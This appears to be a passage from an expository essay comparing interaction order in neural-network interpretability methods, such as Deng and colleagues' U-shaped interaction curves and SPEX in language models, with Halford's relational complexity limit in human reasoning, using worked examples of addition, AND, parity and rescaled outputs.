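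The same cancellation affects the measurement. Deng and colleagues average over contexts before they discard the sign, so an interaction that is strongly positive in half the contexts and equally negative in the other half counts as zero. In a function of ten inputs whose output for each masking is an independent random number, interactions are equally strong in every individual context. But the measure averages 70 contexts at m = 4 and only one at either end, so the result in the middle is typically about an eighth as large. A random function would therefore produce a U-shaped curve too. Trained networks aren't random, and the bottleneck may well be real, but weak interactions and strong ones whose sign varies with the context can produce the same curve.

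Deng and colleagues also trained networks to favour particular context sizes by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises relying on them. The table gives results for AlexNet on two collections of photographs and for a five-layer network on the census data. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy on inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

| Contexts favoured in training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial accuracy, census |
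|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 56.0% | 38.2% |
| Small | 87.0% | 58.7% | 42.4% |
| Middling | 86.7% | 53.9% | 15.9% |
| Large | 88.7% | 56.1% | 7.3% |

Deng and colleagues describe the ordinary accuracies as similar, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for Tiny-ImageNet. The networks differed more in other ways. Those that favoured large contexts were easy to fool and depended more on the layout of the picture, losing more accuracy when the visible patches were scattered than when they formed a block. They also fitted their training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data than that fit would suggest. Context size therefore reflects something real about how a network works, but these classifiers could do without most of their large-context interactions and still perform about as well.

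### The comparison with people

Deng and colleagues infer from the U-shape that there is a "cognition gap" between networks and people, and that the two use different visual concepts. Their example is a photograph of a horse divided into patches. They say that people can make out very little from about 5% of the patches and learn almost nothing from another 5% when they already see 90%, but learn a lot from extra patches in between. Networks show the opposite pattern, with strong interactions at both ends and weak ones in the middle.

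The claims about human vision rest on the picture of the horse and on what seems plausible, not on tests with people. The conference slides repeat these claims without adding data, and the main text of *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* does not compare networks with people.

Deng and colleagues also compare two different quantities: how much information extra patches give people, and how much one patch changes the effect of another in a network. The first can be zero when the second is large. Suppose that either of two patches is enough to identify the horse. Once one patch is visible, the other adds no information, but the interaction between them is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the measure of strength ignores the minus sign. Redundancy of this kind, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that people gain nothing, would count as a strong interaction in a network.

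A fair test would show people the same masked images as the network and calculate the same quantity from how often they recognise the object. Each pair of patches in each context would need four versions of the image, and each version would need different viewers, because anyone who had seen the object in one version would recognise it more easily in another. Even then, the test would measure how people recognise pictures, which need not involve the kind of reasoning to which the limit of four applies.

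Schrimpf (2024) reports an experiment in which fifty people looked at images of objects with broken outlines and chose among twelve categories, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. They did well above chance even with very few fragments, and their performance rose with the logarithm of the number of fragments, so going from 10 fragments to 20 helped as much as going from 20 to 40. This is consistent with the claim by Deng and colleagues that extra pieces add little when people can already see most of the object. But it suggests that each piece helps most when few are visible, which is when Deng and colleagues say it adds almost nothing. The experiment is the better evidence of the two, but it doesn't refute their claim, because pieces of an outline may be more informative than square patches of a photograph.

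### Interactions in language models

Language models take long inputs, so testing every group of words is impractical. A hundred words form about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues get around this by assuming that only a few groups matter. Their method, SPEX, chooses which inputs to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver repair a garbled message. Each important group produces its own pattern of changes in the output across these maskings, and SPEX decodes the pattern to identify the inputs in the group. It can handle about a thousand inputs, but it has to run the model tens of thousands of times.

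Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, and on questions that require counting or arithmetic. To check the results, they used the interactions SPEX found to predict the model's output on new random maskings. The predictions were up to 20% better than those of methods that score each input separately, so the interactions do affect the model's output.

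For the Wikipedia questions, the inputs were whole sentences, and human annotators had marked the ones needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues report that the model's strongest interactions agreed with these annotations. This shows that the model combined much the same sentences as the annotators, who may not have held all of them in mind at once.

Kang and colleagues say that the groups usually contain fewer than five inputs. But they set SPEX to search for groups of up to about five, so it had little chance of finding larger ones.

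In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that larger groups don't add much. They ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and captioned images until its interactions explained more than 90% of the variance in the output. If the search had the same limit of about five, all larger interactions together accounted for less than a tenth of the variance. They also found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to describe the model's behaviour on an input, even when the input was a review of several hundred words. The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the model on masked inputs and then reads the interactions off the trees.

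ProxySPEX relies on a regularity that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. When a group of inputs has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do as well. To measure this, they take the largest coefficients and, for each group, remove one input at a time and check whether the remaining group is also on the list. It was more than 80% of the time. A model that responds only to the complete group can also produce this pattern, so hierarchy does not establish that language models build complicated interactions out of simple ones. For example, if an output is 1 only when five particular words are all visible, its Fourier coefficients are equally large for all 32 subsets of those words, while the AND-type decomposition has just one interaction, of order five.

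Random masking also makes large interactions hard to detect. Each input is visible half the time, so all ten inputs in a group are visible in only one of every 1,024 maskings on average. An output that equals 1 only when all ten are visible has about 190 times less variance across maskings than one that needs only two, even though both equal 1 on the original text. Deng and colleagues use a measure whose largest contexts leave almost the whole input visible, which is one reason they can report strong "high-order" interactions while Kang and colleagues find mostly small groups. The other reason is that the two teams use "order" to mean different things.

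The AND-type formula would avoid the problem with variance, because it gives an interaction among ten inputs the same weight as one between two. Deng and colleagues computed it for small networks trained on the census and television data, where they could check all 4,096 or 1,024 groups. Most interactions were close to zero and only a few were large. Kang and colleagues explain that longer inputs are more difficult because the formula amplifies noise. Calculating an interaction among ten inputs involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output contains a small independent error, the total error is 32 times as large for ten inputs and about a thousand times as large for twenty. Fourier coefficients are averages, so their errors shrink instead.

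In the language models tested, single inputs and groups of fewer than five explain most of the variation in output under random masking. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters, and it doesn't rule out interactions among larger groups that appear only when nearly all of the text is visible.

### The choice of baseline value

All of these methods need something to put in place of a hidden input, and the choice can change the apparent order of an interaction. Suppose a network multiplies five inputs together, and each of them is 1. If masking sets an input to 0, then hiding any input makes the output 0, and the entire output of 1 is a single five-way interaction. If masking sets an input to 0.5, the output with everything masked is 1/32, and each of the 31 possible groups of inputs, from single inputs to the full five, has an effect of 1/32. The totals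 for each order are:

| Value of a masked input | Everything masked | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 | 10/32 | 5/32 | 1/32 |

The network and input are the same in both rows, but the five-way interaction makes up the whole output in one row and about 3% in the other, where pairs and triples contribute most.

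An input that equals the baseline has no measured interactions, because masking it changes nothing. If the baseline is grey, a grey patch of road will seem to play no part in how a network recognises a car, even if the network would respond very differently to a green patch there. A researcher who masked with black would get a different result for the road, but might miss the role of the tyres because they are black too.

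Masked inputs can also be unlike the network's training data. When Deng and colleagues measure interactions in the smallest contexts, almost the whole image is a uniform colour. A classifier trained on complete photographs has not been trained to give sensible outputs for such images, so the strong interactions at the left end of the U may partly be a reaction to the masking. Text models such as Llama raise a similar problem because they learn from complete text, unlike BERT-type models, which learn by filling in masked words and so encounter mask tokens during training.

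One alternative is to fill the gaps with patches from other photographs, which avoids blank areas but produces impossible scenes, such as a horse with part of a bus in place of a leg. Deng and colleagues used average values for all their measurements of context size, so it is unclear how much of the U-shape would remain if they had filled the gaps differently.

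## Experiments in which people interpreted statistical interactions

Comparing a network with a person usually means converting one kind of count into another. Halford and colleagues avoided most of this conversion in two studies by measuring the human limit with statistical interactions. These studies are the most direct evidence that interaction order and relational arity correspond.

Both rest on the principle that people can't interpret interacting factors one at a time, which is also central to *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. In most tasks, people can avoid the limit on how many variables they can consider together by working in small steps. If they can't do this with interactions, then an interaction's order determines how many variables a person must consider together, and an experimenter can increase that number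 by one at a time.

People who reach the limit may not notice. Halford and colleagues suggest that an overloaded person may fall back on a simpler version of the problem, like a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors and then analyses them two at a time. Most of the person's conclusions would still be right. With the restaurant figures, they would predict the right bill for seven of the eight kinds of diner. Testing the limit therefore requires questions specifically about the highest-order interaction.

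### A survey of experienced researchers

The 1998 article describes the first study, a 1994 survey of academic staff and graduate students with experience of statistical interactions. The researchers asked them to name the most complex interaction they could interpret unambiguously and with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and 6 said four-way. Halford and colleagues take the most common answer, three-way, and add one for the outcome variable to get four. They attribute the spread in answers to the imprecision of the test and do not claim that the survey is definitive by itself.

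It is weak evidence because it records only what people believe they can do. Even two-way interactions are easy to misread, as Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues argue in a review of how psychologists use them. One reason is that an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose an important occasion raises a poor diner's bill from 10 to 20 dollars and a rich diner's from 30 to 60. In dollars, the interaction is 60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20. But the occasion doubles both bills, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, where doubling always adds the same amount.

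Statisticians call such an interaction removable. Slides by Rousselet describe a questionnaire in which 100 psychology students and academics judged three interactions, each with a cover story. Only four people correctly identified the removable one. Participants in the 1994 survey were told to ignore effects of scale, so this mistake didn't count against them. Someone who feels confident about three-way interactions may still be drawing the wrong conclusions from two-way ones.

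Networks have the same problem with scale. If two features each add 1 to a classifier's log-odds, starting from zero, they don't interact in log-odds. But the probabilities for the four combinations of features are 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, which gives an interaction of about −0.08. So the order of an interaction depends on the choice of output.

### The bar-graph experiment

In the 2005 experiment, Halford and three colleagues recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all of whom were used to reading this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results on one of six everyday topics, along with an incomplete description. Participants had to choose the wording that made the description fit the graph. Every variable had two levels.

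One topic was cakes, which could be fresh or frozen and chocolate or carrot. The invented ratings below show what a three-way problem involves. The first two columns of numbers correspond to the eight bars in a graph, and someone reading the graph has to work out the last column.

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 4 | 3 |
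| Iced chocolate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Iced carrot | 9 | 2 | 7 |

People prefer fresh cakes, and this preference is stronger for carrot than for chocolate. Among plain cakes, it rises from 1 point for chocolate to 3 for carrot, an increase of 2. Among iced cakes, it rises from 2 to 7, an increase of 5. The three-way interaction is the difference between these increases, which is 3. A description of this pattern might leave out whether the increase is larger or smaller for iced cakes, so that the reader has to decide.

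Interactions among more variables need more bars to graph, so comparing one two-way problem with one three-way problem would also have compared a small graph with a larger one. The researchers therefore compared two separate two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, and two three-way interactions with one four-way interaction. They also kept the amount of text as constant as possible.

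This also closely matches the number of comparisons required. Working through a three-way interaction takes seven comparisons: four between pairs of bars, two between the resulting preferences, and one between the resulting increases. Two three-way interactions therefore take 14, while a four-way interaction takes 15 because it adds only a final comparison between the two halves of the graph.

*How many variables can humans process?* reports that accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and that performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance. Confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), in which Halford recalled that people working on four-way problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

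The drop in performance from three-way to four-way interactions is stronger evidence than the failure on five-way interactions, because the extra difficulty can't come from having more bars to read. A five-way interaction between two-level variables takes 32 bars and 31 comparisons, about twice as many as a four-way interaction, so some of the failure may be due to the size of the problem.

There is also good evidence for the general trend outside this experiment. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, a paper on how to define complexity in problem solving, summarises several studies in which reasoning tasks became consistently harder as people had to process more relations in parallel. But a steady increase in difficulty does not by itself show that there is a limit of four.

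### Whether the outcome counts as a variable

The number four has different meanings in the 1998 and 2005 publications. In a 1998 University of Queensland press release, Halford said that people are generally limited to relations between four variables in parallel. The 1998 article counts the outcome as one of those four variables, which leaves three factors.

The 2005 paper concludes that "a structure defined on four variables" is at the limit of people's capacity. Under the earlier rule, this limit would still be a three-way interaction, and the fall in accuracy at four-way interactions would mark the point where people exceed it. But Halford told the University of Queensland that a four-way interaction can be reframed as "a four-dimensional task", and that four dimensions are the most people can conceive of. Under the earlier rule, a four-way interaction has five dimensions.

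The wording of the problems suggests why the outcome was not counted as a separate variable. The researchers wrote the descriptions so that readers would treat the difference between two bars as a single thing, such as a preference for fresh cakes. That preference combines the outcome (the rating) with one of the factors (whether the cake is fresh or frozen). In the example above, the reader then has three things to relate: the preference, the flavour and the icing. If participants read the graphs this way, they chunked two variables into one, so an interaction of any order involved as many variables as it had factors.

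| Interaction | Variables, with the outcome separate | Variables, with the outcome chunked | Named as their limit in the survey | Result in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 3 | 2 | 10 people | |
| Three-way | 4 | 3 | 14 people | Better than four-way |
| Four-way | 5 | 4 | 6 people | Slower and less accurate |
| Five-way | 6 | 5 | | Chance |

The two studies don't agree exactly under either way of counting. The researchers report chance performance only for the five-way interaction, so people presumably did better than chance on four-way ones. If the limit is the highest order at which people beat chance, the experiment's limit is one higher than the most common answer in the survey. This is probably because the survey asked what people could interpret with confidence, which is a stricter standard than beating chance. Someone who found four-way interactions possible but unpleasant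 to interpret could reasonably have answered "three-way".

Later papers make it even less clear what is being counted. Chuderski describes relational complexity as the number of "independent variables or relation arguments" that a person can grasp at once, but these two counts differ by one whenever the outcome is also an argument. *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) expresses the limit on reasoning as a number of interrelationships between elements, which could give a third count, since four elements form six pairs.

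In *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, Phillips, Wilson and Halford (2009) acknowledge that analysing a task by its relations requires assumptions about what the units are. The units are individual people when a child infers that John is taller than Sue, but whole sets when a child works out that a shop has more fruit than apples.

The simplest way to compare people with networks is to use interaction order for both. The experienced readers in these studies could mostly interpret three-way interactions, struggled with four-way ones and failed at five-way ones. A difference of one hardly matters when a network's interaction involves fifty patches of an image. It matters more for the language models that Kang and colleagues tested, in which the important groups usually had fewer than five inputs, because a group of four is at the limit of what people could interpret.

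### Memory and working on paper

The case for a limit on relations depends on participants having to consider the variables together. But a person can work through the cake problem one comparison at a time, subtracting one number from another at each step. The difficulty is remembering the earlier results. When they reach the last pair of bars, for iced carrot cake, they need to remember two results, the preference for iced chocolate cake and the increase they found among plain cakes. A four-way interaction requires remembering three results and a five-way interaction requires remembering four, in addition to making the current comparison.

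An ordinary memory limit of about four chunks would therefore predict much the same pattern, with four-way interactions just about possible and five-way ones impossible. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* raises this objection to relational complexity in general, pointing out that information a person must keep in mind for later also makes a task more demanding, even if it isn't part of the relation. We would expect the comment about everything falling apart from people who had lost track of their earlier results, though it would also fit people who couldn't grasp the whole structure.

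Letting people take notes would probably improve their scores, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. Halford and colleagues could say that the notes had allowed people to segment the problem, which their theory permits. A better test would keep the number of stored results constant while changing the number of interacting variables. The matched displays don't do this, because two separate three-way interactions never require more than two stored results at once.

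People routinely work out high-order interactions on paper. MRC CBU's *Interpreting a four-way interaction*, a help page from a Cambridge research unit, uses an experiment with four factors: rotation, spectrum, position and side. It splits the data by side, works out the three-way interaction of the other factors on the left and on the right, and compares the two. The same procedure would work for a five-way interaction, with one more round of splitting. The chance performance in 2005 therefore reflects a limit on reading an unfamiliar interaction off a graph, not a broader limit on working one out.

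The type of graph also adds to the difficulty. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) isolate an interaction by removing all the lower-order effects. For a four-way interaction, these are four main effects, six two-way interactions and four three-way interactions. A graph of the raw results shows all 14 mixed in with the four-way interaction. If each factor has two levels, a graph of the four-way interaction alone would have 16 bars of equal length, half pointing up and half down. Anyone could read off the size of the interaction, but it's far from obvious that they would know what it meant about cakes.

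### Practice and later experiments

The participants in the 2005 experiment knew how to read interactions in general, but the data were deliberately fictitious so that participants couldn't have learned these particular patterns beforehand and chunked them. The experiment therefore didn't test how someone who has studied the same five variables for years would perform.

Experience affects how people read these graphs, even for two-way interactions. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, Peebles and Ali (2015) showed experts the same data as bar and line graphs and found that the format did not affect them as it does novices.

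Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment, from two-way to five-way interactions. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) comes closest, with an experiment on how students learn the concept of a statistical interaction. One group warmed up by completing analogies between distant subjects, such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to what?" The other group only judged whether finished analogies were correct. The students who completed the analogies did better on the statistics. Du and Sun's explanation is that the exercise put them in the habit of looking for relations, which reduced the load of the later task. If a short warm-up can change scores on interaction problems, those scores don't measure capacity alone.

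Another of Du and Sun's experiments shows how much performance depends on being able to work in steps. They gave 220 students statements such as "B is less than G" and asked them to put the letters in order, with no time limit and no notes. The average score was 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. The difference was statistically significant, but almost everyone could solve both kinds of problem. Du and Sun classify the four-letter problems as quaternary, even though a person can solve them by placing one letter at a time.

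## Where the two counts disagree

In the bar-graph experiment, interaction order and arity differed by at most one. For other functions they can differ by any amount, and a few small examples with inputs of 0 and 1 show why.

The two counts have similar definitions but combine simpler pieces differently. According to *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), a group of inputs interacts when a function doesn't equal any sum of simpler functions that each leave out one input in the group. A relation is irreducible when joining smaller tables that each leave out one argument doesn't reproduce it. Functions are combined by addition, whereas tables are combined by "and", so a tuple belongs to the joined relation only if it agrees with every table. As a result, adding functions doesn't raise interaction order, and joining tables with "and" doesn't raise arity.

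### Addition

If z = x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1, raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 to z whatever y is. The interaction between x and y is therefore 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the interaction order is one.

For the arity, the reduction test needs the three pairwise tables. The table for x and y contains all four combinations. The table for x and z contains (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and so does the table for y and z. Six triples agree with all three tables:

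| x | y | z | Correct sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

In addition, where x + y = z, every pair of values in the false triple (0, 0, 1) also appears in a correct sum. For example, x is 0 and z is 1 in 0 + 1 = 1. Checking pairs therefore can't rule out the false triples, so addition is irreducibly ternary.

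Halford and colleagues also call addition ternary and a combination of two operations, such as a(b + c) = d, quaternary. This is consistent with their theory, because they use "interacting variables" to mean variables that constrain one another, as x, y and z do in x + y = z. But they blur this meaning with the statistical one when they compare the soccer example to an analysis of variance. With the fourth fact, they say, person and game jointly predict the place, so there are three interacting variables. In x + y = z, x and y also jointly predict z, but they do not interact in the statistical sense.

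The gap grows with the number of inputs. For a sum of n inputs, the most generous version of the reduction test uses every table that leaves out just one argument. A table that leaves out one input allows the total to be off by 1 if changing that input would make it correct. A total that is 1 too high passes every table only when all the inputs are 0, and a total that is 1 too low passes only when they are all 1. So exactly two false tuples survive for any number of inputs, all zeros with a total of 1 and all ones with a total of n − 1. A sum of ten inputs therefore has order one and effective arity eleven. People can add ten numbers without thinking about eleven things at once, because a running total makes every step ternary, but this segmentation doesn't change the relation itself.

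A slightly different sum gives a different arity:

| x | y | x + y | x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The function x + 2y is also additive, but its four outputs are all different, so z determines both x and y. A table of x and z and a table of y and z are therefore enough to recover the whole relation, which makes its effective arity two.

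The dinner bills of 10, 12, 30 and 60 dollars have the same property. Money and occasion interact by 28 dollars, yet the relation between money, occasion and bill is binary because no two cells contain the same bill. Each bill therefore names one combination of money and occasion, like "event 1" in the soccer example. Halford and colleagues objected in the soccer case that someone first has to create the name, but the bill is already one of the relation's arguments. Their psychological definition avoids the problem, because people don't choose a restaurant by working backwards from the bill. The mathematical definition still has the problem, so it is nearly useless for a network's raw score, which usually has so many decimal places that hardly any two inputs share it. If no two inputs share a score, the network has an effective arity of two whatever it computes.

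### All parts present

Suppose a car passes its inspection only if all k parts on a mechanic's list work. If passing counts as 1 and failing as 0, the inspection has a single interaction, among all k parts, so its order is k.

"Roadworthy" can also be a relation, the set of all combinations of part states that pass. It contains only the tuple (1, 1, …, 1). Its effective arity is one because k separate conditions, each requiring one part to work, are enough to define it. This fits Halford and colleagues' remark that adding arguments by conjunction doesn't necessarily make a relation more complex. It also fits how people work, since a mechanic can check fifty parts without considering any two together.

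The answer changes if the result of the inspection is an argument too. With two parts, the relation is z = x AND y, and five triples agree with its pairwise tables:

| x | y | z | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The false triple is a car that fails even though both parts work. Each pair of values in it also occurs in a real car, either one that failed or one with two working parts, so tables of pairs can't rule it out and the relation is irreducibly ternary. With k parts, the tables that leave out one argument also allow one false tuple, in which every part works and the car fails, so the effective arity is k + 1. The same inspection is unary if the relation lists only the cars that pass, and (k + 1)-ary if it lists every car with its result.

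Addition has a similar ambiguity on the side of interaction order. Instead of calculating x + y, a function could take x, y and z as inputs and return 1 if z equals x + y and 0 otherwise:

| x | y | Output when z = 0 | Output when z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction between x and y is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 when z is 0, and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 when z is 1. The three-way interaction is the difference, −2 − 1 = −3. Checking whether x + y = z therefore has order three, while calculating x + y has order one.

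The two counts can disagree even when the function's output is simply whether a tuple belongs to the relation. They agree for checking a sum, but the car inspection has order k and arity one. The order can also be lower than the arity. Suppose three people vote yes or no, and the vote is split unless all three agree. If the votes are written as 1s and 0s, the function a + b + c − ab − ac − bc equals 1 for a split vote and 0 for a unanimous one. Its order is two because no term multiplies more than two votes. But any two people can vote in all four possible ways when the overall vote is split, so the pairwise tables exclude nothing and would count unanimous votes as split. The relation's effective arity is therefore three.

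### Parity

The parity function returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For three inputs, the two decompositions used for networks give these results:

| Inputs in the group | Number of such groups | AND-type interaction of each | Fourier coefficient of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −1/2 |

Apart from the constant, the Fourier decomposition has only one term, of order three, because it is built out of parity functions, as *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) explains. The masking formula produces interactions of every order, and the interaction for a group S is (−2)^(|S| − 1). With ten inputs there are 1,023 interactions, and the one among all ten is −512, even though the output stays between 0 and 1.

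An AND function is the reverse case, with one AND-type interaction and many Fourier coefficients, so *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) favours the AND-type decomposition for functions made mostly of small conjunctions. However, parity coefficients are easier to separate, because parity functions are orthogonal while AND functions overlap with one another. The choice also affects how much computation is needed. *Learning to Understand* (2024) gives a method for finding AND-type interactions that needs a number of model runs roughly proportional to the number of inputs times the number of interactions. This saves many runs when there are few interactions, but parity has as many as possible.

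Both decompositions agree that the highest order of parity is n. Its effective arity, counting the result as an argument, is n + 1, because leaving out any one argument leaves a table with every possible combination of 0s and 1s, which carries no information. Halford and colleagues' rule therefore works exactly for parity, with the arity one higher than the order.

### Rescaling the output

Suppose a function multiplies three inputs that are each 1 or 2. The output depends only on how many of them are 2:

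| Inputs equal to 2 | Product | Logarithm of the product (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 4 | 2 |
| Three | 8 | 3 |

The three-way interaction of the product is 8 − (4 + 4 + 4) + (2 + 2 + 2) − 1 = 1. For the logarithm it is 3 − (2 + 2 + 2) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 0, and the pairwise interactions are zero too. Taking the logarithm therefore reduces the order from three to one. This works for any product of positive numbers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

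The effective arity stays at four. If each input of 1 becomes 0 and each input of 2 becomes 1, the last column of the table is the sum of the three inputs. The product and the sum are the same relation with different labels.

For any relation, giving each value of an argument its own new label leaves the result of the reduction test unchanged, because the test only checks whether entries are the same. The smaller tables still match in the same places, so joining them produces a false tuple exactly when it did before. The interaction formula subtracts outputs from one another, so it depends on the distances between them, and taking a logarithm changes those distances.

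So neither count determines the other. The product and its logarithm have the same arity but different orders, while x + y and x + 2y have the same order but different arities. Halford and colleagues' example of velocity, distance and time is ternary on any scale, but taking logarithms removes the interaction between distance and time in their effect on velocity.

Psychologists have known about such interactions for decades because they often can't directly measure what interests them. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which the probability of a correct answer on a memory test falls faster over time in one condition than in another. The theory is about the quality of the stored information, and the probability of a correct answer may not rise in proportion to quality, so the result doesn't by itself show that people forget faster in that condition.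 Loftus draws four plausible curves relating probability to quality. With two of them, the interaction is also present in quality. With the third it disappears, and with the fourth it reverses, so that people forget more slowly in the condition where they seemed to forget faster.

An interaction is removable if some rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs gets rid of it. Crossing lines on a graph rule this out when each factor has two levels, because the effect of one factor then changes direction. With three levels per factor, an interaction can be impossible to remove even though nothing crosses. Loftus gives this hypothetical table of probabilities, here with one possible rescaling after each arrow:

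| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 → 6 | 0.70 → 8 | 0.90 → 9 |
| q | 0.45 → 4 | 0.50 → 6 | 0.65 → 7 |
| p | 0.10 → 0 | 0.35 → 2 | 0.40 → 3 |

The rescaled numbers are in the same order as the probabilities and are additive, since row q is always 4 above row p and row r is always 6 above it. If the bottom right probability changes from 0.40 to 0.55, each row still rises from left to right and each column from bottom to top, but no rescaling can make the table additive. On an additive scale, 0.70 > 0.65 would mean r + b > q + c, and 0.45 > 0.35 would mean q + a > p + b. Adding these and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c, but in the table the probability for r and a is 0.50, which is less than the 0.55 for p and c.

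Removable interactions are common. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, looked at all 66 significant interactions between pairs of two-level factors in one year of a psychology journal. The lines clearly crossed in only four of them, and in the rest they either stayed apart or touched. Wagenmakers and colleagues call the touching ones "borderline", because whether they can be removed depends on whether two averages are exactly equal, which is hard to establish from data.

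Parity with two inputs has crossing lines, since raising one input increases the output when the other is 0 and decreases it when the other is 1. AND is a borderline case. If its outputs are exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1, no rescaling can remove the interaction. But a network that responds to two parts might give scores of 0.01 with neither part visible, 0.1 with only one and 1 with both. These scores are close to AND's outputs and have an interaction of 0.81, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale they become −2, −1, −1 and 0, and the interaction is zero.

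The outputs usually used to measure a network's interactions differ in this way. *How does this interaction affect me?* assumes the output is a logit, the raw score for a class before the network turns it into a probability. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines interactions separately for probabilities, their logarithms and log-odds.

Interaction order would be less arbitrary if it counted only the interactions that no rescaling can remove, but it still wouldn't match arity. Addition, for example, is a ternary relation but has no interactions even before rescaling.

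### Tokens, pixels and chunks

The examples so far take the inputs for granted, but a network's tokens or pixels need not match a person's chunks. Suppose a language model splits the name "Oppenheimer" into three tokens and recognises it only when all three are visible. Masking the tokens reveals a three-way interaction, but a person reading "Oppenheimer met Groves" treats the name as one argument of a binary relation. If the model also splits "Groves" into two tokens and its output depends on having both names in full, the interaction is among five tokens, while the reader is relating two people.

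Masking larger units lowers the order. In the example "Her acting never fails to impress", the three words "never", "fails" and "impress" had a three-way interaction of 6. If the researcher always masks "never" and "fails" together, only four of the eight scores remain:

| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never fails | 1 |
| impress | 2 |
| never fails, impress | 4 |

The interaction is now 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 1, and its order is two. It is the sum of the old three-way interaction and the two pairwise ones that involve "impress" (6 − 3 − 2 = 1). Merging inputs cannot raise the order, but it can change an interaction's size and sign.

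Some measures give unexpected results when features are merged. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) uses census data in which two columns both describe a person's education. If these are merged, one would expect the new column's interaction with another feature, such as marital status, to lie between those of the two original columns. The Shapley interaction index, a common measure, sometimes gives a value outside that range.

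Interaction order can also be lower than relational arity, because a single input can contain a whole relation. If a researcher masks entire sentences, "John sold Mary the car for ten dollars" is one input. By itself it can only have an effect of order one, but it links a seller, a buyer, an object and a price.

In human cognition, what counts as one unit depends on the person. Phillips points out that many relations distinguish one face from another, yet recognising faces is among the earliest and least demanding skills people learn. He also cites Smith's finding that children under five merged colour and size into a single overall similarity. Adults keep the two apart, so by Phillips's analysis the same comparison of two objects is binary for a young child and ternary for an adult.

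Halford and colleagues show how far chunking can go with an example from physics. Velocity is distance divided by time, but a driver can treat it as one reading on a dial. Acceleration is the difference between two velocities, divided by the time between them. Force is mass times acceleration. Someone who has learned to treat acceleration as a chunk needs only three variables for this last relation. Written out in full, it is

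F = M(s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁)/t,

where M is the mass, s₁ and s₂ are distances, t₁ and t₂ are the times they took, and t is the time between the two velocities. This is a function of six inputs. Its interaction order is four, because multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that each contain four inputs. As a relation it has seven arguments and is irreducible. The same law therefore gives an order of four, an effective arity of seven and, for a physicist, three things to think about.

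### When the counts can agree

Researchers can align the two counts if they fix the variables, the output and its scale in advance, as Halford and colleagues did in the bar-graph experiment. They then only have to decide whether to count the outcome as a separate variable.

If N inputs interact on any scale, the output depends on all of them, so a table of the whole function needs at least N input columns and one output column. The reverse is false because an output can depend on many inputs that don't interact, as in a sum.

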